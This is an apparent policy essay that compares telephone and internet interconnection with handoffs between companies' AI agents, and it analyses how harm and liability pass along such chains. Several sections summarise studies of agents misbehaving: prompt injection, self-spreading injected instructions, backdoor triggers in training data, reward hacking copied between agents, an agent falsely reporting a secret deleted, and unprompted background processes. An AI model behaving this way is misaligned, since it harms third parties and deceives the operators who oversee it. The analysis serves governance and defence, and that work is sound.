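# Lessons from telecom interconnection for safety rules among interoperating AI agents

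## How telephone networks, internet networks and AI agents connect

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions with tools to carry out a task. Many companies run agents for their customers, and one company's agent can now pass all or part of a task to another company's agent, which is called a handoff. Telephone and internet companies have had a similar arrangement for decades, called interconnection, in which they link separately run networks so that the customers of one can reach the customers of another. They have had to work out who must prevent, trace and pay for abuse that starts on one network and causes harm on another. People who write or judge rules for agents face much the same problem.

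Suppose a customer of company A tells A's agent to recover an unpaid debt of $400. A's agent asks an agent of company B, a people-finding service, to find the debtor. B's agent picks a man with the right name but the wrong date of birth, and asks an agent of company C to contact him. C's agent sends him threatening messages until he pays. He has never dealt with any of the three companies. C has a request from B, B has a request from A, and A has an account for a customer whose debt may or may not exist. The technology does not settle who must answer to the man or who could find out what happened. Blycha, Myint and colleagues argued in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Blycha and colleagues have an interest in promoting a legal registry they designed, but the message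 formats support their claim about what the protocols can show.

### One telephone call

The originating provider is the company whose customer places the call. It knows the caller better than anyone else on the path because it has an account, a payment method and usually an address for them. When the customer dials, the provider's equipment sends a short set-up message with the caller's number and the number dialed. Businesses with their own telephone systems often fill in the caller's number themselves, so it can be false.

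The originating provider then looks up which company serves the called number. If it has a direct link to that company, it hands over the call. Otherwise, its software generally picks the cheapest wholesale carrier and sends the call there. That carrier is an intermediate provider, which receives a call from one provider and passes it to another. The next company may be an intermediate provider too, and a cheap route can run through several. Each knows which neighbour sent the call, because it bills that neighbour, and each can read the two numbers in the set-up message. None deals with the caller. Carriers also commonly use equipment at the border of their networks to replace the routing details that a call arrives with. They do this to keep their internal layout private, but it also hides the earlier part of the call's path.

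If the call comes from abroad, the first domestic company to receive it is the gateway provider. The terminating provider delivers the call to the person called, who is its own customer. It knows that customer and which provider handed it the call. It has only a number for the caller and, where carriers use caller authentication, another provider's signed statement about that number.

Payments also pass from neighbour to neighbour. The caller pays the originating provider by the month or the minute. The originating provider pays the first intermediate provider a wholesale rate, often a fraction of a cent per minute, and that company keeps part of it and pays the next. In many countries the last carrier pays the terminating provider a charge for delivery. In the United States, regulators have cut most of these charges to zero since 2011, and the terminating provider recovers its costs from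 its own subscribers. An intermediate provider therefore earns money on the minutes it carries whether or not the calls are legitimate, and it has contracts only with the companies on either side. Each company records the time, the two numbers and the neighbours involved for billing. Nobody designed these records for safety, but they are the only trace of the call's whole path, and each company holds only its own.

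### Peering and transit

Data travels across the internet in packets, each labeled with the addresses of its sender and destination, and networks pass the packets along until they arrive. The internet consists of more than 80,000 independent networks, according to the Internet Society's *Interconnection and Regulated Traffic Obligations* (2025). Far fewer are internet service providers or carriers. Woodcock and Frigino counted 7,557 of these in *2016 Survey of Internet Carrier Interconnection Agreements* (2016). Every link between these carriers is either transit or peering.

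Under a transit agreement, one network pays another for a connection to the rest of the internet. Under a peering agreement, two networks exchange traffic to and from their own users, usually without payment, and neither may use the other's transit links. For example, a small web-hosting firm might buy transit from a carrier. That carrier peers with a larger one abroad, which sells transit to a home user's internet provider. A packet from the firm to that user crosses four networks and depends on three agreements, only one of which the firm signed.

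These are private agreements. Many countries legally require telephone companies to interconnect, but internet networks mostly choose their own partners, usually without a written contract. In a survey by the research organisation Packet Clearing House, more than 99% of peering agreements were handshake agreements. An Internet Society brief credits the internet's growth partly to the absence of what it calls cross-network responsibility, which means that a newcomer needs a link to only one well-connected network and no arrangement with any network beyond it. The brief advocates against laws that would make online services pay access networks, and it discusses costs and quality of service but not abuse. The same absence is much less attractive when dealing with abuse. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) recounts that the early internet protocols could not verify the sender's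 address in a packet. A network in the middle could therefore carry an attack for someone it had no contract with, under an address that nobody had checked.

### One handoff and one tool call

Agents' messages travel over the internet, but internet carriers see only encrypted traffic, so the companies that run the agents play the role of telephone providers. Their agents mostly connect through two open protocols. Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets an agent give work to another agent, in April 2025. Anthropic, an AI developer, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to a tool or data source, in November 2024. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, now hosts both.

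In the debt case, A's agent starts by fetching B's agent card, a file at a fixed place on B's website that describes what B's agent can do and how to reach it. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists fourteen fields in the current version of the card. Eight are required, including a name, a description and a list of skills. The optional fields include the organisation behind the agent, the signature and how callers must authenticate themselves. The language model in A's agent reads the descriptions and decides whether to send B the work, normally with no human review.

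A's agent then sends a message. In *A2A v1.0*, a builder's guide by Ghumare (2026), the example message is an English sentence asking for a driving route to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls. B's system opens a task, gives it an identifier and reports its progress. The task may pause while B's agent waits for more information or for authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. B's system returns the result as an artifact, such as a document, an image or a table of data. A's agent sees none of the tools, memory, model or plan that B's agent used. A can ask B to cancel a running task, but the A2A specification does not guarantee that this will work.

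B hands off to C by the same procedure, and this is where information gets lost. AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity systems for agents, reviewed the protocol's data fields in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). Each message contains identifiers for itself, its task and the wider conversation, a marker for which side sent it, the content, and optional additional data. No field names the operation that the sender wants, so the receiving agent infers it from the text. No standard field names the customer at the start of the chain, either. A2A guidance from 2025 keeps the identity of users and clients out of the messages and leaves it to the web connection, so C can check only that B is calling. C's system also issues a new identifier for its task. Unless B volunteers more, C knows as little about A's customer as a terminating telephone provider knows about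 a caller three carriers away.

The pause for authorisation has no equivalent in a telephone call. If C's agent reaches a step beyond its authority, it can stop and ask B, and B's agent can pause its own task and ask A, and so on until the request reaches a person. That could have saved the man in the example if C's agent had recognised that it should ask about a threat. But, as AGNTCY points out, A2A does not define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it.

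Each agent's workings are deliberately kept secret so that competitors can cooperate without revealing their methods. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that this secrecy also makes liability harder to assign, and they expect companies to need fuller audit trails than the protocol guarantees.

Commercial links between agents resemble the pairwise contracts of telephone carriers. To call a partner's agent, someone usually has to register with the partner's system and exchange a secret, once per partner and per agent. But A2A has no charge per task, and Ghumare notes that Google Cloud and PayPal are building payment authorisation as a separate protocol alongside it. A handoff therefore does not automatically produce the billing record that every telephone call does.

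To send its threats, C's agent might call a messaging tool through MCP. The short sample call that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published with its July 2026 release contains the name of the tool ("search"), the input ("otters"), the protocol version, and the name and version of the calling software. C's agent would instead name a tool that sends texts and give the man's number and the wording as input. The tool's name also appears in a header, so a gateway can block or allow the call without opening the rest. The messaging tool's operator therefore receives the exact action but no reason for it. B and C received reasons in prose but not the exact action, so anyone who wants both has to join records from different companies.

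### How far the two protocols have spread

MCP is very widely used. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), whose figures run to November 2026, reports about 656 million downloads of MCP's two main software kits in 30 days. Download counts overstate the use of any software, since automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. The official registry of MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, is a somewhat better guide. It listed 64,935 servers on 15 November 2026, up from nearly 2,000 a year before. Many more are not in the registry. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 potential servers as early as February 2026, and add that the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers.

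The evidence on A2A adoption is mixed. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol and that Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built it into their cloud platforms. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) gives examples of its use between companies. Huawei's phone assistant hands long tasks to agents inside other firms' apps, and Tencent's WeChat is connecting to phone makers' assistants so that they can start messages and calls. Both foundations, however, have an interest in promoting the protocol. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 public agent cards, fewer than one for every 100,000 domains. Their search would miss agents that companies connect privately, so 310 is a minimum. Even so, it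 suggests that handoffs between agents with no prior connection are still rare on the open internet, while tool calls are already routine.

Interviews with companies fit that picture. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, found that in mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately building systems of connected agents. Where one agent did route work to another, it usually passed on the full context in a single step, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. The telephone industry got most of its rules against abusive calls after the abuse had become a mass nuisance, but there may still be time to set rules for agent handoffs before problems become widespread.

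### Three tiers of common rules

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers, according to the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can change or stop any of them. The telephone equivalent is a call between two customers of the same company, which holds both accounts and can trace the call or cut it off without asking anybody.

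Under federated governance, several organisations accept a shared set of rules, which they either agree among themselves or take from an intermediary such as a marketplace. Each organisation can govern only its own agents. Domestic telephone companies under a national regulator are in roughly the same position, except that telephone rules are legally enforceable, whereas a marketplace may have no sanction beyond expulsion.

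In open environments no central body governs, and agents should distrust each other at first. Common standards apply only as far as participants adopt them. These environments are less orderly than internet peering and transit, where every packet crosses links that two neighbouring networks agreed to set up, so there is always a neighbour to complain to. An agent that reads an unfamiliar agent's card and sends it a task may have no agreement with anyone. Email is a closer comparison, since a mail server routinely accepts messages from servers it has had no previous contact with.

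A single chain of handoffs can involve more than one tier. If A and B belong to the same marketplace but B's agent found C through a public card, the marketplace's rules protect A's customer during the handoff from A to B, but no specific rules cover the handoff from B to C. A may not know that the second handoff took place.

### Telephone roles in the agent chain

The telephone terms fit agents imperfectly. The biggest difference is in the middle of the path. An intermediate carrier delivers the conversation unchanged, while B's agent decides whom to pursue and writes a new request in its own words, so B looks more like a subcontractor than a carrier. The end of the path also differs. The person who receives an abusive call is a paying customer of the terminating provider, which gives that provider some reason to care, but the man in the debt case is not a customer of any provider involved.

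| Telephone role | Counterpart in the agent chain | What it knows | Where the likeness is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller | The principal, on whose behalf the agent acts (A's customer) | The real purpose of the task | A caller does the talking; a principal leaves wording and method to an agent |
| Originating provider | The company whose customer starts the task (A) | The customer's account and the original instruction | A's agent chooses how much of the instruction to pass on |
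| Intermediate provider | A company whose agent accepts a task and hands part of it on (B) | A's credentials and A's request | B's agent interprets and rewrites the task |
| Gateway provider | The first domestic company whose agent accepts a task from abroad | The foreign company's credentials and request | No standard field in an A2A message records a country |
| Terminating provider | The company whose agent takes the final action (C) | B's request, the action taken and the person affected | C's agent can create the harmful content itself |
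| Person called | The person whom the action affects | Whatever C's agent sends | Often has no contract with any company in the chain |
| No clear equivalent | The operator of an outside tool that C's agent calls through MCP | The tool's name, the input and the calling software | Carries out the action without seeing the task behind it |
| No clear equivalent | The developer of the language model inside an agent | Depends on who runs the model | Shapes the agent's behaviour without a place on the path |

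## How harm passes from one provider's agent to another's

The man in the debt case could have been harmed in at least four ways. A's customer may have invented the debt and used three companies to extort a stranger. An attacker may have taken control of B's agent and changed the sum or the target. Everyone may have been honest, but A's agent may have left out the debtor's date of birth when it summarised the request for B. Or every agent may have worked as intended, but the collection agents of forty other creditors read the same credit record that morning and contacted him too.

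The company that can stop the harm differs in each case. Company A can stop the lying customer because it holds that customer's account. Company B can stop the attacker because it runs the agent that the attacker took over. The lost date of birth is a fault in the link between the two companies, and either could fix it. The forty collectors have no link with each other, and none of them can see that there are forty.

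Real chains of companies are still rare, so they have provided little evidence yet. Most of what researchers know comes from laboratories, simulations and systems that a single organisation runs. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic expects interactions between agents to increase very soon but is unsure what they will look like at scale.

### A malicious customer uses the chain

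A chain hides a dishonest customer from C, which receives only a request from B. It can also let the customer do things that A would have refused to do, such as send texts in bulk. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program that lacks permission to do something gets a program with permission to do it. Reid and colleagues consider agents especially prone to this problem because developers generally do not train language models to question the authority behind an instruction.

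In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents against dishonest users in a live laboratory. They ran six agents on separate virtual machines and gave them email accounts, persistent memory, access to Discord and almost unrestricted use of their machines. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

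In one test, a researcher copied the Discord display name of the owner of an agent called Ash. In a channel where the researcher had already made suspicious requests, Ash checked the account number behind the name and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier dispute. Ash accepted the name and deleted its own memory and instruction files when asked. Later, a researcher used the same trick to tell Ash that a fictitious man was planning to hurt people. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list, and within minutes other participants were asking about it. Only an unrelated account suspension kept Ash from also posting it on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

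The agents resisted many other attempts. One refused to forge the sender of an email, and another refused to broadcast a disguised malicious message to other agents. When a researcher made the same file request to two agents separately, one refused and the other complied. The first then warned the second, which agreed to refuse in future. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that certain failures exist and did not estimate how often they occur. The Claude model is also well behind Anthropic's current ones. Still, Ash's mistake has a close telephone equivalent. A caller cut off by one company can open an account with another, which knows nothing about the old complaints.

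### A compromised or hostile agent in the middle

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so anyone who can put text in front of B's agent may be able to steer it. This is called prompt injection. Shapira and colleagues regard it as a structural feature of such systems that engineers cannot simply patch.

One of the researchers persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and to keep a link to it in memory. The document was on a web page that the researcher could edit, and later edits added special days with special duties. Ash then emailed another agent to try to make it shut down, and removed several people from the server. It also shared the link with a second agent without being told to, which gave the researcher a way to influence that agent too. An inspection of Ash on the day it saved the link would have found nothing wrong,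 because the harmful text was added later. A marketplace that tested B's agent only once, when B joined, would miss a later change in the same way.

Such instructions can also be written to copy themselves, so that each agent that reads them passes them to the next. Lee and Tiwari, cited by Reid and colleagues, named this "prompt infection" in 2024. Some evidence from deployment suggests that people are trying it. Riegler and Gautam, also cited by Reid and colleagues, counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents in Moltbook posts, 60 of them duplicates from one source. Most of these attempts may have failed.

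B may not know that its agent is hostile. In lab experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, poisoning a small part of a model's training data created a hidden trigger that made agents leak confidential information more than 80% of the time. Every company that builds an agent on such a model inherits the trigger, so B could pass any check on its ownership and security practices and still endanger A.

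### Instructions that change on the way

Much of the harm in agent chains may come from plain misunderstanding. Reid and colleagues describe a study of multi-agent systems in which roughly a third of failures came from poor coordination, such as agents withholding information or failing to ask for clarification.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) audited 292 programs built by a system in which one agent plans the work and describes it in free text to a second agent, which writes the code. In 29 of them (9.9%), the first agent left out a detail that the second needed. Most of these omissions were in a compliance-review task, where the affected programs scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44. The true rate is probably higher, because the audit put details that arrived too late in a different category. Both agents also had the same designer. Agents from separate companies could well do worse, but the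 audit did not test any.

An instruction can lose its force as agents pass it along, even if its words survive. Suppose A's customer says to contact the debtor only after confirming his date of birth. B's agent might tell C that the date of birth is "still to be confirmed" and ask it to go ahead. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) deals with this problem, in which an unmet condition stays in the shared account of a task but no longer stops agents from proceeding. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) reviews findings by Wang and colleagues that handoff summaries tend to keep facts but drop the limits on how an agent may use them. Important details can also disappear during long tasks. Wibowo and Polyzos explain in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) that a model can hold only so much text at once, and software that trims the oldest text may remove a safety instruction or a record of a patient's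 allergy.

Agents can also come to treat another agent's error as fact. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which the non-profit Sage lets agents from several developers work together. In mid-2025 one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. A second agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them it did not exist. These were real agents with real email accounts, but one organisation ran the whole experiment and could eventually step in.

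The usual remedy is a structured handoff, where the sending agent fills in a form with required fields. An empty date-of-birth field would have stopped B's agent before it picked anyone. Forms work less well between companies, because two firms can give the same field different meanings. Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples. A might use "authorised" to mean that a customer has asked for something, while C might take it to mean that a lawyer has checked it.

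### Harm with no wrongdoer

Suppose several shops on an online marketplace each tell an agent to maximise profit. Each agent learns that rivals match its price cuts and often follow its price rises. Prices settle above the competitive level, although no agent has contacted another and no shop has asked for collusion. Assad and colleagues, whom Reid and colleagues cite, found something like this among German petrol stations. After stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors. Those algorithms were used in real markets, but they were not language models. The evidence Reid and colleagues cite of price collusion between language-model agents comes from simulation.

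The companies that run colluding agents profit from the collusion at their customers' expense. None of these companies has a reason to complain, so a rule that relies on complaints between neighbours would not work against collusion.

Correlated switching doesn't require learning. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which an energy retailer cuts its price slightly and a hundred thousand shopping agents could move their users to it on the same day. The retailer raises its price to cope, and the agents all leave for the next one. They compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped to briefly wipe about $1 trillion off US share values. There is some reason to expect agents to move together. Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.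 Agents from competing companies may therefore be less independent than they look, especially if the companies rent the same model.

### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other without an attack. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with the design of each experiment fixed in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with a test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade code written to fool the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it fooled the test anyway.

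Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, each labeled to show whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid did not plant the first cheat in this experiment. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, and Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that code that passed the tests would be accepted.

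Rejecting the cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. A rejected cheat that stays in a shared record still shows other agents a method that passes the test, whereas a blocked phone call reaches nobody and no other caller learns from it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. Timing also mattered when an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, since 20% cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if the system had already accepted it.

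Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate test, a new agent given only written notes from an agent exposed to cheating was not much more likely to cheat (39%) than one whose predecessor had seen an empty record (32%). This is mildly encouraging for handoffs between companies, where the receiving agent normally gets a message rather than the sender's whole history.

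These were controlled coding tasks involving no separate companies, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. About four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found the opposite ranking in a different setting, where an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. How often cheating spreads in a commercial chain would therefore depend heavily on which models the companies use and what their agents can see of each other's work. A marketplace that displays accepted work to all its members would most resemble Vaid's teams.

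### A relayed call and a rewritten task

A carrier passes on the caller's words as they are, and every route it might pick ends at the phone that the caller dialled.

B's agent has much more freedom, since it picks the debtor, brings in C and words the new request itself. A harmless request can therefore become harmful at B. B's rewording can also remove any sign of a harmful purpose, so that C receives a polite request to locate someone who is hiding from A's customer. The rewording may also change B's legal position, and it leaves each company with a different wording of the task in its records.

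Rewording a request also weakens signatures. Carriers can sign a statement about a caller's number, which is useful to the receiving carrier because the number should arrive unchanged. A could sign its request too, and B could forward the signature, but it would cover only A's words, not B's version of them. *Signed but Not Safe* makes a similar point about signed lists of requirements, which are only as faithful as the agent that drew them up.

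Unlike a call, a task can also branch and continue. Shapira and colleagues asked Ash and another agent to respond to each other's messages. The two kept going for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens (the small units of text that models process) and designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested. When a researcher asked Ash to watch a file, it started two background programs with no stopping point and reported the job done. Internet telephony guards against endless forwarding by putting a counter in each set-up message. The counter usually starts at 70, every server that handles the message reduces it by one, and a server rejects the call when the counter runs out. The standard fields of an A2A message include no such counter, although companies could add one.

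This freedom has an advantage for safety. An intermediate carrier cannot tell a threatening call from a harmless one, and in most countries it would break the law by listening in to find out. B's agent has to read the request to do its job, so it can notice that something is wrong and refuse, as several of the laboratory agents did. That is a reason to expect more of intermediate agent providers than regulators expect of intermediate carriers.

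### Harm on the return path

The sound that comes back over a telephone line can harm the caller. In the one-ring scam, for example, a fraudster rings briefly and hangs up, hoping people will call back an expensive number. But a person hears that sound, and it cannot change how the caller's telephone company handles the next call.

A result from B or C enters the working text of A's agent, which may act on it. Reid and colleagues describe a popular tool server that an attacker has taken over. It still returns the data that agents expect, along with hidden instructions. Some agents obey the instructions. Others pass them on when they summarise the result for a partner's agent, and within hours the instructions are active in dozens of organisations that do no business with one another. The scenario is hypothetical, but evidence supports parts of it. Wang and colleagues found that poisoned tool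 descriptions on live MCP servers were highly effective against agents. Qu and colleagues found that instructions hidden in the documentation of "skills", add-ons for agents, got past the defences of four major agent frameworks, and public vulnerability records already contain real incidents.

A false result can itself cause harm. A researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The owner could still see the message in the mailbox on the mail company's website. If C's agent reports a task as completed, A's agent has little other evidence, and it may close the customer's case, release a payment or start another task. A can stop its own agent when it learns the truth, but it cannot recall data or cancel a commitment that has already passed to another company.

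A therefore needs protection from the companies it sends work to as well as from its own customers. Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent treat everything a remote tool returns as untrusted and set aside anything that looks like an instruction. This is sensible but hard to do completely when the model receives data and instructions in the same form.

### Which of these harms telecom rules were built for

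Telephone rules against abuse were designed mainly to stop malicious customers. They assume that the caller wants to deceive or harass the person called, that the originating provider can identify the caller, and that the companies in between can help trace the call. These assumptions carry over fairly well to a customer who abuses a chain of agents, as long as the request still carries some indication of where it came from.

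Telecom rules only partly address hostile intermediaries. Regulators have long dealt with carriers that knowingly bring in illegal calls or let false numbers through. They have also dealt with carriers that harm the caller. Some US carriers failed to complete calls to rural areas, where delivery was expensive, and callers heard ringing when no phone was ringing. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecom regulator, banned false ringing in 2013. Investigators can detect these abuses from numbers, call records and test calls. But to find out whether B's agent altered a task, someone has to compare what B received with what it sent and judge whether the meaning changed. Telecom rules have no method for this because carriers do not rewrite conversations.

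Telephone engineers treated bad lines and lost call set-up information as faults, which they handled through technical standards and quality targets. The abuse rules never covered distorted instructions. The engineers' approach also suits agents, as with structured handoffs, but no telephone standard has had to preserve the meaning of a request.

Telephone companies have seen failures without a wrongdoer, though simpler ones. In January 1990 a software fault spread from switch to switch through AT&T's long-distance network and blocked about half of its calls for nine hours. Radio phone-ins can overload an exchange when thousands of people dial at once, so operators limit calls to that number. Such a limit might slow a rush of shopping agents, but it would not prevent price collusion, where each agent sends a normal amount of traffic. Stock exchanges offer a better model for both problems,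 because they watch the whole market for suspicious patterns and halt trading when prices move too fast. Reid and colleagues propose similar monitoring and automatic pauses for agents, along with compulsory delays before some transactions take effect. Unlike a marketplace, the open internet lacks the operator these measures require, one that can see all the agents at once.

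## Who is liable today when a chain of agents causes harm

If the man in the debt case sued, each of the three companies could blame the others. A passed on a customer's request, B found a name and arranged the contact, and C relied on what B sent. A telephone carrier that connects a threatening call has a much better defence. In most countries the law treats it as a conduit, which carries other people's messages without starting them, choosing who receives them or changing them. A conduit is generally not liable for what the messages contain, and a company in the middle of an agent chain might hope for the same protection.

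### The protection that carriers enjoy

In the European Union the protection comes from Article 4 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online intermediaries that took the rule over from a directive of 2000. It applies to a company that transmits its users' information over a communication network or gives them access to one. The company is not liable for the information if it meets three conditions:

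- It does not start the transmission.
- It does not select the receiver.
- It does not select or change the information.

The company has to meet all three conditions. Short-lived automatic copies made in transit and technical changes that leave the content intact do not disqualify it. A court can still order a conduit to stop an infringement, and a company that deliberately helps a user break the law loses the protection.

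US law is similar in that liability depends on who made the call. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts automated calls and texts. In 1992 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided that a carrier is not liable for illegal calls that it merely transmits, unless it is highly involved in them, or has actual notice of them and fails to take steps to stop them.

The FCC returned to the matter in 2015, after several phone apps had begun to send texts for their users. Glide, a video messaging app, wrote invitations and automatically texted them to everyone in a user's contact list, with little or no control by the user. The FCC held that Glide counted as the sender of those texts. YouMail, a voicemail app, answered missed calls with an automatic text, but the FCC held that it did not count as the sender because the user's settings determined who got a text and what it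 said. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2025, courts no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the statute. Even so, the two rulings are a close precedent for software that sends messages by itself.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, bases liability on knowledge. Its Telemarketing Sales Rule bars anyone from giving substantial assistance to a telemarketer while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that the telemarketer is breaking the rule's main prohibitions. The conscious-avoidance wording prevents a carrier from protecting itself by leaving complaints unread. In 2020 Globex Telecom, an internet telephone company, and its associates agreed to pay $2.1 million to settle the FTC's first consumer protection case against such a company. The FTC alleged that Globex had carried calls for a scheme that falsely promised to cut people's credit-card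 interest rates.

### The conduit test applied to company B

Article 4 covers companies that transmit information, and B sells a people-finding service, so B would struggle to fall under it. B could reply that its system received a request and sent one on. If a court accepted that argument, it would then consider the three conditions.

*Starting the transmission.* A asked B only to find the debtor. B's agent decided that someone should contact him and opened a new task with C. The message that led to the threats therefore began with B, although B would have done nothing without A's request.

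*Selecting the receiver.* Telephone carriers also choose the next company on the route, and they keep their protection because the dialled number determines who answers. B might therefore defend its choice of C as routing, but it cannot defend its choice of the man that way, because its agent decided which of several people matched the name.

B's agent changed the information when it rewrote the request. A carrier may convert a call from one sound format to another, but that is only a technical change.

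B fails all three conditions, and failing one would be enough to disqualify it. C fails more plainly, because its agent wrote the threats. Even A would struggle, because its agent chose B and turned the customer's instruction into a request of its own. A telephone company in A's position would be safe.

Some companies in the chain would keep the protection. The internet carriers that move the encrypted traffic meet every condition for it, and a relay service that forwards agents' messages unread to the address the sender gave would too. One company may run both a relay and an agent, so the protection has to depend on which service caused the harm.

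The American tests lead to much the same result. B's agent resembles Glide more than YouMail, since it chose the recipient and the wording without asking anyone. B might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for what others post. But Section 230 does not protect a company that helped create the information at issue, even in part.

Knowledge is a harder question, because B's agent read the request but perhaps no employee did. Courts usually treat what employees learn in their work as known to the company, but it is unclear whether they would extend this to text that a language model processed and nobody saw. A company that switched off its agents' logs to avoid finding out would come close to conscious avoidance.

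The Digital Services Act only defines when a company is exempt from liability. If B falls outside that exemption, the man still has to prove a claim against it under ordinary law.

### The argument for protecting intermediate agents

B's best defence is that nobody at B chose the man. Its software handled a customer's request automatically, like any other request, much as a search engine picks and orders results without endorsing them. *Google France* (2010) gives this view some support. The EU's highest court held that Google's advertising service could qualify for the protection given to companies that store other people's information if its role was merely technical, automatic and passive, even though Google's software decided which advertisements appeared beside which searches. However, the court added that any part Google played in drafting the advertisements would be relevant, and B's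 agent drafts everything it sends.

Holding B liable could also shut out small companies. If A's customer invented the debt and A's request looked routine, B had no practical way to discover the lie. If B is liable anyway, it may deal only with large partners that can pay for its losses. The Internet Society credits the internet's growth to the absence of this kind of responsibility for distant networks. Liability could also lead B to notice less abuse, because if reading a task exposes B to claims, B has a reason to build agents that read less and forward more. EU law addresses a similar worry about online platforms by providing that a company does not lose its protection merely because it looks for illegal content in good faith.

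The economic argument is strong for lies that B could not have detected but weak for the wrong date of birth, which was B's own mistake and which no upstream company could have prevented. Full conduit status would excuse both, so a narrower defence would fit better. It would protect B from liability for false information that it received and passed on faithfully, as long as it had no warning, but not for anything its agent chose, added or left out. Negligence law may already lead to roughly this result, since it requires only reasonable care, but B would have to defend a lawsuit to find out.

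### Autonomy as an excuse

Regulators in several countries agree that a company cannot escape responsibility by saying that its agent acted alone. In the UK, the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October 2026, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November, the four regulators wrote to ministers, setting out what they expect of firms that launch such agents (DRCF, 2026). An earlier discussion paper, *The Future of Agentic AI* (DRCF, 2026), explains the reasoning but is not official policy. An agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility for obeying the law, and a single shopping assistant could fall under all four regulators.

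The competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), is more specific in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). Under this document, a business is responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. The business should check that the supplier trained the agent to follow consumer law, have a person monitor the results, and act quickly when something goes wrong. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. However, the CMA wrote this for businesses that deal with their own customers, and the man in the debt case is not a customer of any of the businesses involved.

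FTC chair Andrew Ferguson made a similar argument at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) reports that he compared agents to tools and said nobody blames a tool for doing what someone told it to do. Ferguson added that where companies had described systems acting beyond human control, later reviews of the audit trails showed the systems carrying out instructions. These conference remarks do not bind a court, and news reports differed on whom they were aimed at. *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) presented them as a warning to businesses that use agents, while Reuters, according to Hennis, thought they were aimed at developers.

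California has put the principle into a statute, AB 316. Since 1 January 2026, it has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that another company was more at fault, as A, B and C could each argue in the debt case.

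### Duties by role

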